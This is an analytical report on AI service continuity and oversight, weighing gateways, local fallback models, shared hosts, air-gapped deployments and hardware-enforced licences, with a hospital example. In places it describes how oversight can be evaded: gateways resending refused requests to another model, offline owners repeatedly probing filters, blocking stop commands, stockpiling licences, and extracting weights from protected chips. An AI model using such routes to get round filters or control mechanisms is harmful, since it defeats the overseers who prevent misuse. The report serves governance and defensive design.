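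The gateway also adds a point of failure. At 99.9 percent availability, it would be down for 8.8 hours a year, far longer than two independent providers would be down at the same time, so a way to bypass it is useful. A gateway doesn't help when the building loses its network, or when a common-cause failure or a government order affects both providers.

Most central oversight remains in place under this arrangement. Each provider still screens the requests it receives and can ban the account, and a provider that receives the forwarded history can screen the whole conversation. But the records are now split between two companies, so each may see too little to recognise a pattern. A gateway can also defeat misuse prevention if its owner sets it to treat a refusal as an error, because it will then send every refused request to the next model on the list. The platform for life-science researchers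 that Anthropic banned worked much like this. A well-run gateway can instead help prevent misuse, because its owner can keep a complete log of every request.

### A weaker local model in reserve

The simplest form of this arrangement sends all work to a central model and uses the local one only when the central one is unavailable. It keeps working through both network outages and provider faults, as long as the local machine has power.

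Many systems instead divide the work all the time. A router reads each request and selects a model to answer it. A cascade lets the small model answer first, scores the answer, and passes the request to the large model if the score is low. *AI's future is being split between device and cloud* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how Intel and the AI company Perplexity promoted such a split at a trade fair in Taipei, while Apple builds it into its operating systems. Mitchell points out that Intel has a commercial interest in the idea, and that the company that controls the interface may also control the routing. If the routing software runs on a company's servers, an outage there can leave the user unable to reach a local model that still works.

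A cascade also loses its last step in an outage, because it can't pass hard questions to a stronger model. *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines two alternatives, in which the local system reasons for longer before answering or hands the question to a person.

They trained a small model so that its activations after reading a question predict whether it will answer correctly, and its activations at the end of an answer predict whether that answer is right. If the activations suggest that a direct answer is wrong, the model tries again with written reasoning. If they suggest that the new answer is also wrong, the system can withhold it and refer the question to a person.

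They tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of American medical licensing exams, with the option of referring questions to a person switched off:

| Method | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 78.8% | 9.8 s |
| Always reason first | 86.2% | 81.0 s |
| Reason only when the direct answer looks wrong | 85.7% | 33.0 s |

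Selective reasoning gains 6.9 percentage points and adds 23 seconds per question. Reasoning about everything gains another half a point and takes another 48 seconds. These times are for a data-centre graphics card, so a laptop would probably be slower. The selective method answers about 109 questions an hour if it handles them one at a time, which is fewer than four per person in a department of 30.

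These results probably overstate how well the method would work in an emergency. Alkiek and colleagues trained the predictions on questions from the same sets they tested, and they cite earlier work in which such predictions transferred poorly to other kinds of question. An outage tends to bring unusual requests. A discharge summary also has no single correct answer to train on. An option to refer questions to a person is still worth building in, because a doctor can handle a withheld answer more safely than a confident wrong one.

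The hospital has to set up the local machine in advance with the model's weights, the software to run them, the standing instructions that staff normally use with the central model, any reference works the model consults (such as a drug database), and a way to log in without the internet. The machine also needs copies of unfinished work, or the local model will start every case without knowing what has already been done. Long conversations may not fit in the smaller machine's memory, so someone should decide beforehand what to cut.

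If the switch to the local model is automatic and the screen looks the same, a doctor may not notice the change and may trust the weaker model as much as the usual one. The screen should show which model is answering, and the hospital can have the central model recheck the summaries written during the outage once it is back online.

The more often the local model runs, the less the central provider can monitor. If the central service is available 99.5 percent of the time, a local model that runs only during outages is in use for about 44 hours a year, and the provider can monitor requests the rest of the time. If a router sends 80 percent of requests to the local model every day, which is plausible given the share of queries that local models handle well, the provider sees only a fifth of them. Someone who wants to hide a request can also choose the local model. But the strongest model, which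 has the most dangerous abilities, stays on the provider's servers, where the provider can still screen every request to it.

### Is today's weak model last year's frontier model?

An obvious objection to keeping only the strongest model under central control is that this year's new capabilities will soon be available in a free download, so the arrangement only delays the danger from local models.

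This is largely right about capability. The lag is at least ten months for models that fit on one graphics card, and it was only about five months for the ability to build complete exploits.

Whether an old capability is still dangerous depends on the field. A delay gives defenders time to fix the flaws that a model that builds exploits can find, but it helps much less in biology. If a developer rated a model as able to give novices real help with a biological weapon, a local model with the same ability a year later would be just as dangerous, and nobody would be screening the requests.

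Central control of a hazardous capability lasts about as long as open models take to catch up. Dividing work between central and local models can't extend that period, but a hospital's local fallback doesn't shorten it either. If the hospital downloads a model that is already public, a criminal gains nothing from the extra copy, because the risk came from publishing the weights. The hospital can also choose the weakest model that does the job, since writing discharge summaries doesn't require the ability to build exploits.

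The same delay determines how useful the fallback is. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a workshop held in June 2026, describes two possible futures: one in which a few leading companies pull far ahead, and one in which open models stay competitive for most purposes. In the first, central oversight of the most dangerous abilities lasts longer, but staff who have come to rely on the central model will find the local one a poor substitute. In the second, the local model is a good fallback, but central oversight doesn't last long. The memo leaves open which future is more likely. It also notes that it is often unresolved which uses need frontier AI and which can manage with "good enough" AI. A hospital has to settle this for its own uses before it picks a fallback.

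### Open weights on a shared host

Fifty hospitals could pay one organisation to run an open model for all of them instead of each running its own copy. The host might be a company in the same country, a public agency or a body that the hospitals own together. Once it has downloaded the weights, no developer or foreign government can withdraw them remotely. It can also afford much more hardware than a single hospital can, enough to run a model the size of Kimi K3.

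Companies that could do this already exist. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) surveys products that promise countries more control over their AI. The regional cloud companies it covers include OVHcloud in France, STACKIT in Germany and SIAM.AI in Thailand. These companies mostly advertise that data stays within the country or region and under its law. That is a promise to limit who can see the data, and it doesn't make the host responsible for oversight.

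Some sovereignty features make oversight harder. Microsoft offers a cloud in which customers hold their own encryption keys and can make their stored data unreadable to Microsoft. This protects a hospital's data from foreign access, but if the hospital encrypts its request logs in the same way, the host can't search them for misuse.

The duties below would make the host an overseer. They are a suggestion, worked out from what oversight requires.

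| Duty | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Check who each customer is, and have organisations identify their own users | Linking requests to a person and refusing someone already banned |
| Keep requests and answers for a fixed period, with strict rules on who may read them | Tracing a fault or a fraud back to its start |
| Screen requests for the most dangerous uses | Blocking them before the model answers |
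| Report serious incidents to an authority, the developer and other hosts | Correcting the same model elsewhere |
| Replace or withdraw a faulty model within a set time | Correcting the fault for every customer at once |
| Admit outside inspectors | Oversight of the host itself |

Sharing the host would restore much of the ability to notice rare faults. A dosing error that one hospital would see about once every 500 days would appear about every ten days at a host serving fifty such hospitals, and the host could warn all fifty as soon as a pharmacist at any of them reported it.

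The obvious weakness is that users can leave. A banned user can switch to a laxer host, or run the same weights on a rented server or at home. Strict hosts may also lose honest customers who dislike the checks or the cost. Leaving would be harder if a government imposed the same duties on every host and server rental company in the country, but users could still turn to hosts abroad. As with a ban on hosting, the duties would be more effective for a model like Kimi K3, which few people can run at home, than for GLM-5.3.

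The duties would work best where customers need something else from the host. A hospital host could connect the model to patient records, or a health insurer could pay only for summaries from an approved host. Grid operators have the same advantage over rooftop solar owners, who want to stay connected. Fraudsters, unlike hospitals, have no good reason to accept such terms, so this arrangement is much better at catching mistakes in ordinary use than at preventing deliberate misuse.

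A shared host protects users from the withdrawal of a foreign service but not from a cut cable, and its own failure would affect all fifty hospitals. Its logs would hold patient data from all of them, so it would attract thieves, and a state that ran it could use it for surveillance. It would still need foreign chips. American export controls on Nvidia's products delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, and a host that can't replace broken chips will slowly lose capacity. Governments may also plan more than they can build. Stanford FSI notes that many such national projects lack clear funding and technical expertise.

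### Closed weights in the customer's building

Google sells Gemini for use on customers' premises through Google Distributed Cloud, which comes in a connected version and an air-gapped one with no link to the internet or to Google. The air-gapped version went on general sale on 27 August 2025, while the connected one was still in preview, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025).

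For the connected version, the customer buys a Google-certified server with eight Nvidia H200 processors, and a Google technician installs the software. The model runs inside virtual machines, which are sealed sections of the server. According to Google Cloud's documentation, the server must keep proving to Google over the internet that it is running the approved software, a process called attestation. If this contact stops for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it resumes.

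The connected version therefore adds little continuity, even though the hardware is in the building. It would keep working through a 20-minute network fault, but in a three-hour one users would lose about two and a half hours. A failure of Google's attestation service could presumably stop it too, as could a hardware fault, since each deployment is a single machine. Its main benefit is privacy. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* says that customers can keep all their data on their own premises while Google supplies, deploys and manages the software. However, Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025) mention that some operating measurements go to Google's monitoring service. The notes also say that the keys software uses to reach the model expire after 14 days, and that customers must ask Google to disable a service.

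The air-gapped version is a much larger purchase. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped frequently asked questions* puts the minimum at four racks of equipment, which Google or a trusted partner can manage. Its datasheet, *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks*, describes the system as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". It keeps running if the network and every outside service fail, as long as the building has power.

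Its logging system runs inside the customer's data centre. According to Google Cloud's *Logging overview*, it keeps infrastructure audit logs for 2,000 days, platform audit logs for 400 and operational logs for 90 by default, and customers can change these periods or send copies to their own security systems. Audit logs record what users and administrators did, but not necessarily the text of every request. In April 2026 Google announced a gateway for such sites that logs every call to a model (Sambi 2026, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*). If Google staff run the site, they may be able to read some of these logs there, but Google can't search them from outside.

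Customers bring updates into an air-gapped system by hand. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* tells them to download the software on a connected machine and carry it in on a portable drive. For a smaller air-gapped appliance, Google Cloud's *Update and patch device* tells the operator to download a signed package, check the signature, copy the package to a USB drive, check it again on the isolated side and start the upgrade. A faulty update can't reach every site overnight the way CrowdStrike's did, but an urgent correction also has to wait until somebody carries it in.

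| | Connected version | Air-gapped version |
|---|---|---|
| Without internet | Stops after 30 minutes | Keeps running |
| Records of use | Customer's data stays on site; Google gets some operating measurements | On site |
| Updates | Google manages the software | An operator carries them in |
| Can Google stop it from a distance? | In effect yes, by ending the attestation contact | Google's documentation mentions no way to do so |

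The last entry needs some caution. Google can't send a command to a machine with no connection, but the documentation doesn't rule out a licence that expires, so a buyer should ask whether the licence does. Google can also apply pressure more slowly by no longer supplying updates, repairs and staff.

Even with the air-gapped version, Google keeps some oversight that it would lose with open weights, because it knows who its customers are. If it found that a model gave wrong doses, it could contact each of them, and a contract could oblige them to install the correction or stop using the model. But Google can't monitor them, and misuse by a customer would be as hard to detect as on any private machine.

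Customers also don't get Google's best model. The documentation for the connected version lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash, which belongs to a lighter and faster line. In April 2026, Sambi announced newer Flash models for the connected version, in preview on newer Nvidia hardware.

### Who controls the hardware in law

Suppose the US government repeated its June 2026 order, this time against Gemini, and the order required Google to end the attestation contact. A German hospital using the connected version would lose the model after half an hour, even though the server, the data and the model were all on its own premises.

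Yasmine Abdillahi, writing for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, explains that US export controls generally apply to the technology and the company, wherever the server is. Requiring AI companies to host models locally therefore protects a government less than it might expect, because the US government can still put legal pressure on the American parent company. Abdillahi focuses on Africa, which she considers particularly at risk because it has almost no AI infrastructure to fall back on. She thinks switching to Chinese providers would only replace one foreign dependence with another.

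Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, which both sell sovereignty products, have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues read these promises as admitting that software controls don't remove exposure to American law, and conclude that sovereignty products often rearrange dependence instead of ending it. Their institute has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, which if anything makes the criticism more credible.

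Changing who owns and operates the service helps more than moving the server. The French defence company Thales owns most of S3NS, which runs a cloud built on Google's technology. A French operator can refuse an American demand for data more easily than Google can, but it would still depend on Google for new software, which an export order could cut off. Amazon's European cloud is separate from its other systems and has staff who live in the EU, but Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries, so Meinhardt and colleagues consider its legal protection narrower.

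An air-gapped machine would keep running after such an order, at least until it broke down or a licence expired. The order and the contract would determine whether the hospital could lawfully keep using it, and the hospital might get no more security fixes. Meinhardt and colleagues also report doubts about how isolated some of these systems are. If a European host had already downloaded open weights, the US government would have no provider to instruct, although it could still restrict chips and future models.

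Abdillahi compares the June order with the 1990s, when the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and American companies sold deliberately weakened versions abroad. Those controls ended partly because open-source alternatives made them hard to enforce. She warns that AI could be divided in the same way, with full capability at home and a weaker version for everyone else. A foreign hospital could then have working hardware, a valid contract and good legal advice, and still get an inferior model.

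## Oversight built into local hardware and licences

Google's connected version of Gemini stops after 30 minutes without contact, while the air-gapped version keeps running but Google can't monitor it. An intermediate design would let a closed model run through a long interruption, but only for a fixed time, and would keep a record for an overseer to read later. Companies already sell some of the parts this would need, while others are still only proposals.

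### How an answerable local model would work

Suppose a provider lets a hospital run a closed model on a server in the hospital's basement. The arrangement could work like this:

1. The provider encrypts the weights before sending them. The hospital can copy the file, but it is useless without the key.
2. The server's processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment. Other software on the machine can't read or alter what happens there, and neither can the hospital's administrators. The weights exist in readable form only inside this area.
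3. When the server starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software in the protected area and signs it with a secret key that the chip's maker built in. This is attestation. If the fingerprint matches approved software, the provider sends the key to the weights.
4. The provider also sends a time-limited licence, a signed file that names the machine and an expiry date. The server renews it every day while it is online. If the licence expires, the protected software deletes the key.
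5. A filter in the protected area checks every request and answer. The fingerprint covers the filter too, so a hospital that removes it no longer gets the key.
6. The protected software signs each entry in a log and adds a fingerprint of the previous entry, so a deleted entry leaves a visible gap. The server delivers this delayed log after it reconnects.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British research funder ARIA, proposes a more ambitious version. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that checks everything going in and out. Breaking into the enclosure would wipe the secret keys and could destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses. The second processor could also block the chip unless the owner installed new firmware at set intervals, such as every three months.

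Petrie and colleagues focus on agreements between states, but one use they describe, "controlled deployment", would suit the hospital. Under it, a model runs only on approved chips and only with its safeguards in place.

### Which parts exist

Microsoft sells offline versions of several AI services, including speech recognition, translation and document reading. The licence file has an expiry date and is also the key that decrypts part of the software. Customers have to apply, and Microsoft accepts only organisations it considers strategic customers or partners. Cartesia, which makes voice AI, also offers a licence file for customers without internet access.

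Protected processing is also commercially available. NVIDIA builds it into its H100 and B200 chips, and Google Cloud offers remote attestation for machines that customers rent. Buck writes in *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI* that the newer Blackwell chips, on which Google is previewing Gemini for customers' premises, can keep prompts encrypted so that even the people who run the hardware can't read them.

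Google DeepMind has tried a related idea on a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The trial was designed to keep both the test questions and the model's weights confidential (Abdullahi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks*).

Licences enforced by the chip itself are still a proposal. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) designed a minimal version that a manufacturer could install through a firmware update. He estimated three months for a first working version and six for a sturdier one, and thought the H100 probably had the necessary security features. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) thinks engineers could soon build chip licensing on today's commercial security features, but he thinks a version able to resist a state with physical access to the chip needs more research. He cites an estimate of 18 months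 to four years to develop such hardware, and another four years before enough chips have it.

| Part | Furthest stage so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted model files | On sale | Protection from an owner who can read the machine's memory |
| Protected processing | On sale | Evidence that it resists an owner with laboratory equipment |
| Attestation | On sale for rented machines; Google's connected Gemini depends on it | Proof, for each answer, of which model produced it |
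| Time-limited licence | On sale for software; a proposal for AI chips | A chip that enforces it |
| On-device filter | Available as ordinary software | A filter that the owner can't separate from the weights |
| Signed delayed log | On sale for usage totals | A signed record of requests and answers |
| Sealed enclosure with a second processor | Proposal | Years of engineering |

None of the products above combines all six steps for a large language model.

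### Moving a host's controls into the machine

On their own servers, large providers already use all seven enforcement mechanisms from Ansari's list. The right-hand column below is a judgement about what could still work on a protected local machine.

| Enforcement mechanism | On a protected local machine |
|---|---|
| Deciding which customers get access | Yes, through the licence |
| Filtering what the model writes | Yes, but the filter stays as it was at the last update |
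| Keeping the service within a region | Roughly, by timing how long signals take to reach a known server |
| Limiting how much each customer can use | Yes, with a counter in the protected area |
| Restricting an agent's actions | Partly, because the owner can carry out a blocked action by hand |
| Isolating the tools an agent uses | Only if the tools also run in the protected area |
| Suspending a customer or a model | Only by refusing to renew the licence |

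Ansari's adversary analysis explains why the protected area is necessary. On an ordinary local machine, the owner can remove controls trained into the model or built into the software that runs it, and controls at the provider don't reach the machine. Encrypted weights stop the owner retraining the model, and attestation reveals changes to the software.

He also rates how well each mechanism works when the organisation running the model is itself the adversary. All seven enforcement mechanisms are adequate if that organisation has few resources. If it has moderate resources, only two of the 20 mechanisms are adequate, namely attestation and signatures on a model's reasoning and tool calls. The ratings are for commercial hosts, and the one for attestation assumes that hosts will start to offer it. Still, they suggest that a hospital's protected server should depend more on cryptography than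 on the hospital's promises.

A central provider can ban an account that keeps testing its filter, but the owner of a disconnected machine can try thousands of wordings against an offline one. The protected software could count blocked requests and stop at a limit, though the limit has to allow for false alarms. At the false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent used earlier, a hospital making 200 harmless requests a day would have about four blocked in 21 days. Stopping at the first blocked request would soon shut the hospital down. A limit of 20 would rarely be reached by chance in that time, but it would let an attacker fail 19 times without being stopped.

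Some misuse looks the same as legitimate use, so no filter can detect it. In an example from Petrie and colleagues, a device can't tell whether a user searching for software flaws means to repair them or exploit them.

### How long the licence should last

A licence that lasts L days lets a model run for up to L days after it loses its connection. It also lets a copy run for up to L days after its last renewal, even if the provider has withdrawn permission. If the licence is renewed daily, a 3-day licence has between two and three days left when the connection fails, and a 21-day licence has between 20 and 21.

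| Event | 3-day licence | 21-day licence |
|---|---|---|
| Three-hour outage | Keeps running | Keeps running |
| Two-week storm | Stops after 2 to 3 days, then 11 to 12 days without the model | Keeps running |
| 18-day refusal to renew | Stops after 2 to 3 days, then 15 to 16 days without the model | Keeps running |
| Withdrawal of a dangerous model, if the owner disconnects | Runs for up to 3 more days | Runs for up to 21 more days |

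The storm row assumes that the hospital has power. The refusal lasts as long as the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 did at its shortest.

The longer licence gets the hospital through all three interruptions, but it also keeps a withdrawn model running for up to three weeks. The general condition is

longest interruption to survive + time between renewals ≤ L ≤ longest time a withdrawn model may run

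A hospital that wants to get through an 18-day refusal to renew needs a licence that lasts at least 19 days between renewals. If the overseer wants every withdrawn copy to stop within three days, no licence satisfies both. The machine can't respond differently to a broken cable, a justified recall and an unjustified cut-off, because in each case the renewal doesn't arrive.

A stop command doesn't solve this. Petrie and colleagues point out that the owner controls what reaches the device and could block the command, so refusing to renew the licence is the only reliable way to stop it. A stop command would still work within minutes on an honest owner's connected machine, however long the licence lasts. The three weeks matter when a machine loses its connection or its owner disconnects it on purpose.

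Even the 3-day licence is a large improvement on Google's 30 minutes. The renewal service could fail for almost two days without stopping any machines, which gives engineers time to repair it. If it stayed down longer, every machine would stop within about a day of the others, a common-cause failure like CrowdStrike's faulty update. Google Cloud Dedicated, a version of Google's cloud that local partners run, is at the other extreme. According to *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026), a partner can run it for up to 12 months without contact with Google and can block updates. Google plans to offer Gemini there but has given no date. Twelve months would be long enough to keep a hospital's service running through almost any dispute, but far too long to wait for a recall to take effect.

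### Licences that count running time

A licence with an expiry date needs a clock that the owner can't set back, so Petrie's design limits the licence by the chip's clock cycles instead of by date. His example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in 6.8 days. The licence names one chip and carries a serial number, which the chip permanently records so that nobody can reuse the licence.

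If a licence counts chip cycles, a model kept in reserve uses up its allowance only while it is running. Three days of running time would last more than a year and a half on a chip that runs only during outages, for about 44 hours a year. This suits the hospital, but it also means that a withdrawn copy could be stored unused for a year and then run for three days.

In the simplest form of Petrie's design, the chip loses any unused allowance when it is switched off. After a power cut, the hospital would have to start a new licence, so it would need spares. But an owner with six spare 3-day licences could run a withdrawn model for 18 days after the current licence ran out. Petrie suggests that regulators could ask for attested proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more. That would prevent stockpiling, but it would also leave the hospital without spares.

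The permanent record may have room for only tens or hundreds of licences over the chip's life. A hundred licences used one after another would last 300 days if each ran for 3 days, or almost six years if each ran for 21 days.

### What a delayed log can reveal

Ordinary business software already ties licence renewal to usage reports. F5's *Manage licensing in disconnected (air-gapped) environments* tells the customer to export a usage report every 30 days, submit it from a connected machine and carry the renewed licence back. HPE's *Billing in Air-Gapped Environments* describes a similar monthly routine, with a short grace period after the licence expires. These reports help the seller check and charge for use. Like the records from Microsoft's offline services, they show how much the software is used, but they wouldn't reveal a wrong drug dose or a fraud.

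A log for oversight would have to include the requests and answers, which are small enough to store. A machine that writes 40 tokens a second without a break for 21 days produces about 73 million tokens, or roughly 300 megabytes of text.

The delay is a bigger problem. If somebody misuses a disconnected model on the first day of a 21-day licence, the overseer may not learn of it for three weeks, and then needs time to read the log. The Chinese dating-app studio sent its 2.36 million messages in two weeks, so it could have finished the whole campaign before a 21-day licence expired. With a 3-day licence, the studio would have had to hand over a log after about 500,000 messages or lose the model.

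Requiring owners to submit the log before they can renew their licence sets a deadline, but an owner who has finished with the machine can ignore it. The overseer would then know only that the log was missing, which could also happen because a storm had cut the connection. Delayed logs work much better for a hospital that wants to keep its licence. If its model gave wrong doses during a two-week storm, the log would show afterwards which patients were affected, though too late to prevent the first errors.

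### Three ways to soften the trade-off

Nobody appears to have tested any of these on a licensed AI model, so the judgements below rest on analysis and the numbers are invented for illustration.

**Less capability as the licence ages.** The model could run normally for three days without renewal, then in a restricted form for the next 18 days. Ansari describes a scheme from the research institute RAND in which a chip drops to 1 percent of its performance when its licence expires. If the hospital's server normally generates 4,000 tokens a second, it would then generate 40, enough for a 400-token discharge summary every ten seconds. The hospital could manage at that speed, and a mass fraud would be much slower, but somebody who wanted one dangerous answer would wait only seconds.

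Removing abilities would work better than reducing speed. After the third day, the protected software could disable agentic use and coding and accept only tasks on an approved list, such as writing discharge summaries. This helps when the dangerous use differs from the useful one, but not if the provider withdrew the model because it gets doses wrong, since a discharge summary could then contain a wrong dose.

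**Renewal by several independent parties.** Petrie and colleagues suggest that a licence could be valid if any one of several governments signs it, or only if a majority or all of them do. Suppose three parties can renew the licence, each with a 5 percent chance of wrongly refusing in a crisis and a 90 percent chance of refusing in time when a recall is justified.

| Who must sign | Chance of a wrongful stop | Chance that a justified recall works |
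|---|---|---|
| One party alone | 5% | 90% |
| Any one of three | 0.01% | 73% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 97% |
| All three | 14% | 99.9% |

Requiring signatures from two of three parties does better on both counts than relying on a single party. The figures depend on the parties deciding independently, which three companies under the same government would not do. The parties would also need enough information to judge a recall within days. For the related case of shared control over training large models, Ansari found no prototype and no settled answer to what happens when one party doesn't respond.

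**A weaker unrestricted model after expiry.** The hospital could use a 3-day licence for the strong model and switch to an open-weight model when the licence expires. If the weaker model can do 80 percent of the work, the hospital would lose at most 12 × 0.2 = 2.4 days' worth of work in a two-week storm, instead of 12. In the 18-day refusal, it would lose at most 3.2 days' worth instead of 16. The strong model would still stop within three days of its last renewal.

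This is the most promising of the three because it needs no new kind of hardware. But the licence must apply to the model, not the chip. Petrie's chip performs no calculations without a licence, so the weaker model would stop too, unless the hospital kept it on another machine.

Petrie and colleagues suggest a similar idea for chips, a "baseline ruleset" that stays in force after a licence expires. They compare it to a bill of rights. It could include permanent permission to run particular approved models. They warn that permanent approval is risky because people may discover a model's dangers long after its release, and that nobody could reliably force owners to install a corrected baseline.

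### What the owner can still do

The owner has the machine and unlimited time to tamper with it. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, an older kind of protected area, with attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt. Attackers can also learn secrets by measuring a chip's power use or timing. Ansari concludes that hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because preventing it entirely is unrealistic.

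Evidence of tampering is less useful for weights than for chips. Petrie is somewhat reassured that a physical attack is hard to repeat on thousands of chips, which is reasonable for export controls. But an attacker who extracts a model's weights from one machine can copy them to any number of others, where no licence applies. Each additional customer site therefore gives attackers another chance to steal the weights. This is a good reason to keep the most dangerous models out of customers' buildings.

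Stronger protection can also reduce continuity of service. *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) describes an appliance from which the model disappears when the power is cut. This makes the model harder to steal, but a hospital that lost power in a storm would lose the model too unless it had reliable backup power.

None of this affects open weights that people already have. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b alone has over 3 million downloads a month. New chips designed to run only licensed models could block these weights, but older graphics cards would still run them.

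Ansari rates attestation, signatures and usage limits as the best mechanisms against a state that runs its own servers, but even these offer only partial protection. A state could compromise the keys behind attestation and signatures, and usage limits apply only while it needs somebody else's service. Petrie and colleagues are hopeful that sealed enclosures could eventually resist even states, but they concede that the necessary physical security could take several years.

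### Privacy, ownership and the power to refuse

A signed log of every request would undermine privacy, one of the main reasons for running a model locally. A law firm that stopped using a provider's servers to protect its clients would gain little if the provider later received the log. The protected software could encrypt the log so that the overseer could open it only after an incident, perhaps with a second key held by a court. It could also routinely send the overseer totals and keep the text on site. Both methods would protect privacy but make unreported misuse harder to find.

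Owners can also object that a machine they paid for should do what they tell it. The objection is weak for a rented closed model, because the customer agreed to the terms and can use the server for something else. It is much stronger for a chip that needs a regulator's permission to do any work. Petrie and colleagues propose that small groups of chips always be free to run, partly because restricting them would be futile when anybody can get some unrestricted computing power.

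The most serious objection is that whoever renews the licences can disable users' chips. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system of this kind would have "significant potential for abuse". Ansari thinks many states would reject it, because the power to disable chips remotely would give its holder leverage over them. Petrie would not let chip makers decide on licences, since they might grant one to avoid bad publicity.

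One alternative is hardware that can prove what a machine has done but can't stop it. Petrie and colleagues argue that this would give governments no new power to coerce anyone. It would also leave a dangerous model running until somebody went to the building to shut it down. If the hardware enforces licences, longer licences at least limit sudden abuse. A foreign hospital with 20 days left on its licence has time to go to court or install another model, whereas the June order took effect at once.

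## Choosing an arrangement and testing it

A hospital that uses AI for a dozen jobs rarely needs the same arrangement for all of them. It can choose in five steps, taking one service at a time:

1. List the services that use AI, and the model and provider behind each. Shelby warns that such lists are often incomplete, because AI arrives inside purchased products or a team adds it to its own work without registering it. Several minor uses of one provider's model can also add up to a serious loss when they all stop together.
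2. Set an impact tolerance for each service, both for time without the AI and for wrong answers.
3. Find the least capable model that stays within the tolerance, by trying candidates on the organisation's own past cases. Start with no model at all, since a database, a paper form or a colleague may be enough.
4. Judge the harm that model could do if nobody outside could see it. Consider how anyone would notice its mistakes, and what a malicious user could do with it that a free download wouldn't already allow.
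5. Choose the arrangement that keeps the service within its tolerance and preserves the most oversight.

Organisations that begin with the last step tend to buy the strongest model their hardware can hold, and then have to guard more capability than the work requires. The steps can also conflict. If the only model that meets the tolerance is too dangerous to run unobserved, the organisation should go back to step 2 and pay for people to cover the gap.

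### What each arrangement keeps

The first three columns after the name show which losses of service an arrangement survives, and the last three show who still has each part of oversight. Anything that runs on the premises also needs electricity there.

| Arrangement | Provider or cloud fault | Lost network | Legal cut-off or withdrawal | Monitoring | Misuse prevention | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
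| Central hosting, one provider | No | No | No | Provider | Provider | Provider, for everyone at once |
| Several central providers | Usually | No | Only if one provider is unaffected | Each provider sees part | Each provider, but a banned user can switch | Each provider, for its own model |
| Central model with a weaker local one in reserve | Yes, at lower quality | Yes, at lower quality | Yes, at lower quality | Provider, except during outages | Provider for the strong model, owner for the weak one | Provider for the strong model, owner for the weak one |
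| Open weights on a shared host | Yes, unless the host itself fails | No | Yes, if the order does not reach the host | Host | Host, until the user leaves | Host, for all its customers |
| Closed weights in the customer's building | Connected: 30 minutes. Air-gapped: yes | Connected: 30 minutes. Air-gapped: yes | Connected: no. Air-gapped: probably, for a time | Customer | Customer, under the provider's contract | Provider supplies the repair, customer installs it |
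| Hardware-controlled local running (not yet on sale as a whole) | Until the licence expires | Until the licence expires | Until the licence expires | Overseer, through a delayed log | Built-in filter | Overseer, by refusing renewal |
| Unrestricted local running | Yes | Yes | Yes | Owner | Owner | Owner |

The entries for closed weights describe Google's two versions of Gemini, and another seller's terms could differ.

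An organisation worried only about provider faults can stop at the second row and give up little oversight. Network outages are harder to plan for, because nobody outside the building can oversee the model live if it keeps answering during one. The organisation has to decide how long the model may run this way and how much it should be able to do while it does.

### How long an outage to plan for

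*U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) reports that 81 percent of physicians in the American Medical Association's 2026 survey used AI. Hospitals therefore need a plan for working without it, and the guidance on losing other computer systems suggests how long a loss the plan should cover.

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, advises them in *Preserving patient safety after a cyberattack* (2023) to prepare for four weeks or longer without critical technology. In May 2026 it launched a voluntary programme with the American Hospital Association that assesses whether a hospital can keep care safe for 30 days or more (AHA, 2026).

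William Walders, the Joint Commission's chief digital officer, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Is your hospital ready for a prolonged IT outage?* that the average clinical outage lasts 28 days. He was promoting the programme, and the figure can't describe ordinary faults, since most of the hospital services that failed in the CrowdStrike outage recovered within six hours. It is more plausible for serious cyberattacks, though some hospitals recover from those much faster. Princeton Community Hospital in West Virginia had computers running again 36 hours after a ransomware attack. Four weeks is therefore a severe case but a reasonable one to plan for.

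### A hospital group with three uses for AI

Suppose a regional group runs three hospitals and uses AI for clinical notes, medication queries and defending its computer network. This example is invented, and a real hospital would have to measure its own workloads.

**Clinical notes.** Doctors write 1,200 notes a day, 180 of them in the busiest hour. A note takes five minutes with the central model and 15 by hand. Writing them all by hand would add 200 hours of work a day, or 25 eight-hour shifts. The group can manage that for 12 hours by postponing other work, but not for four weeks.

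At 500 tokens a note, the busiest hour requires 25 tokens a second. The best small desktop in Voltgrid News' tests produced 40 tokens a second with a 27-billion-parameter model. If reading the patients' records takes up half of the machine's time, it can write notes at an average of 20 tokens a second. The group puts one such machine in each hospital. Any two can handle all the notes if the third breaks, and each can serve its own hospital if the links between them fail. If doctors spend two extra minutes checking each note from the weaker model, the extra work falls to five shifts a day.

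Step 4 raises little concern here, because the model is small and already public. Wrong doses are the main danger, and the doctor who signs the note can catch some of them. The group chooses a central model with a local one in reserve.

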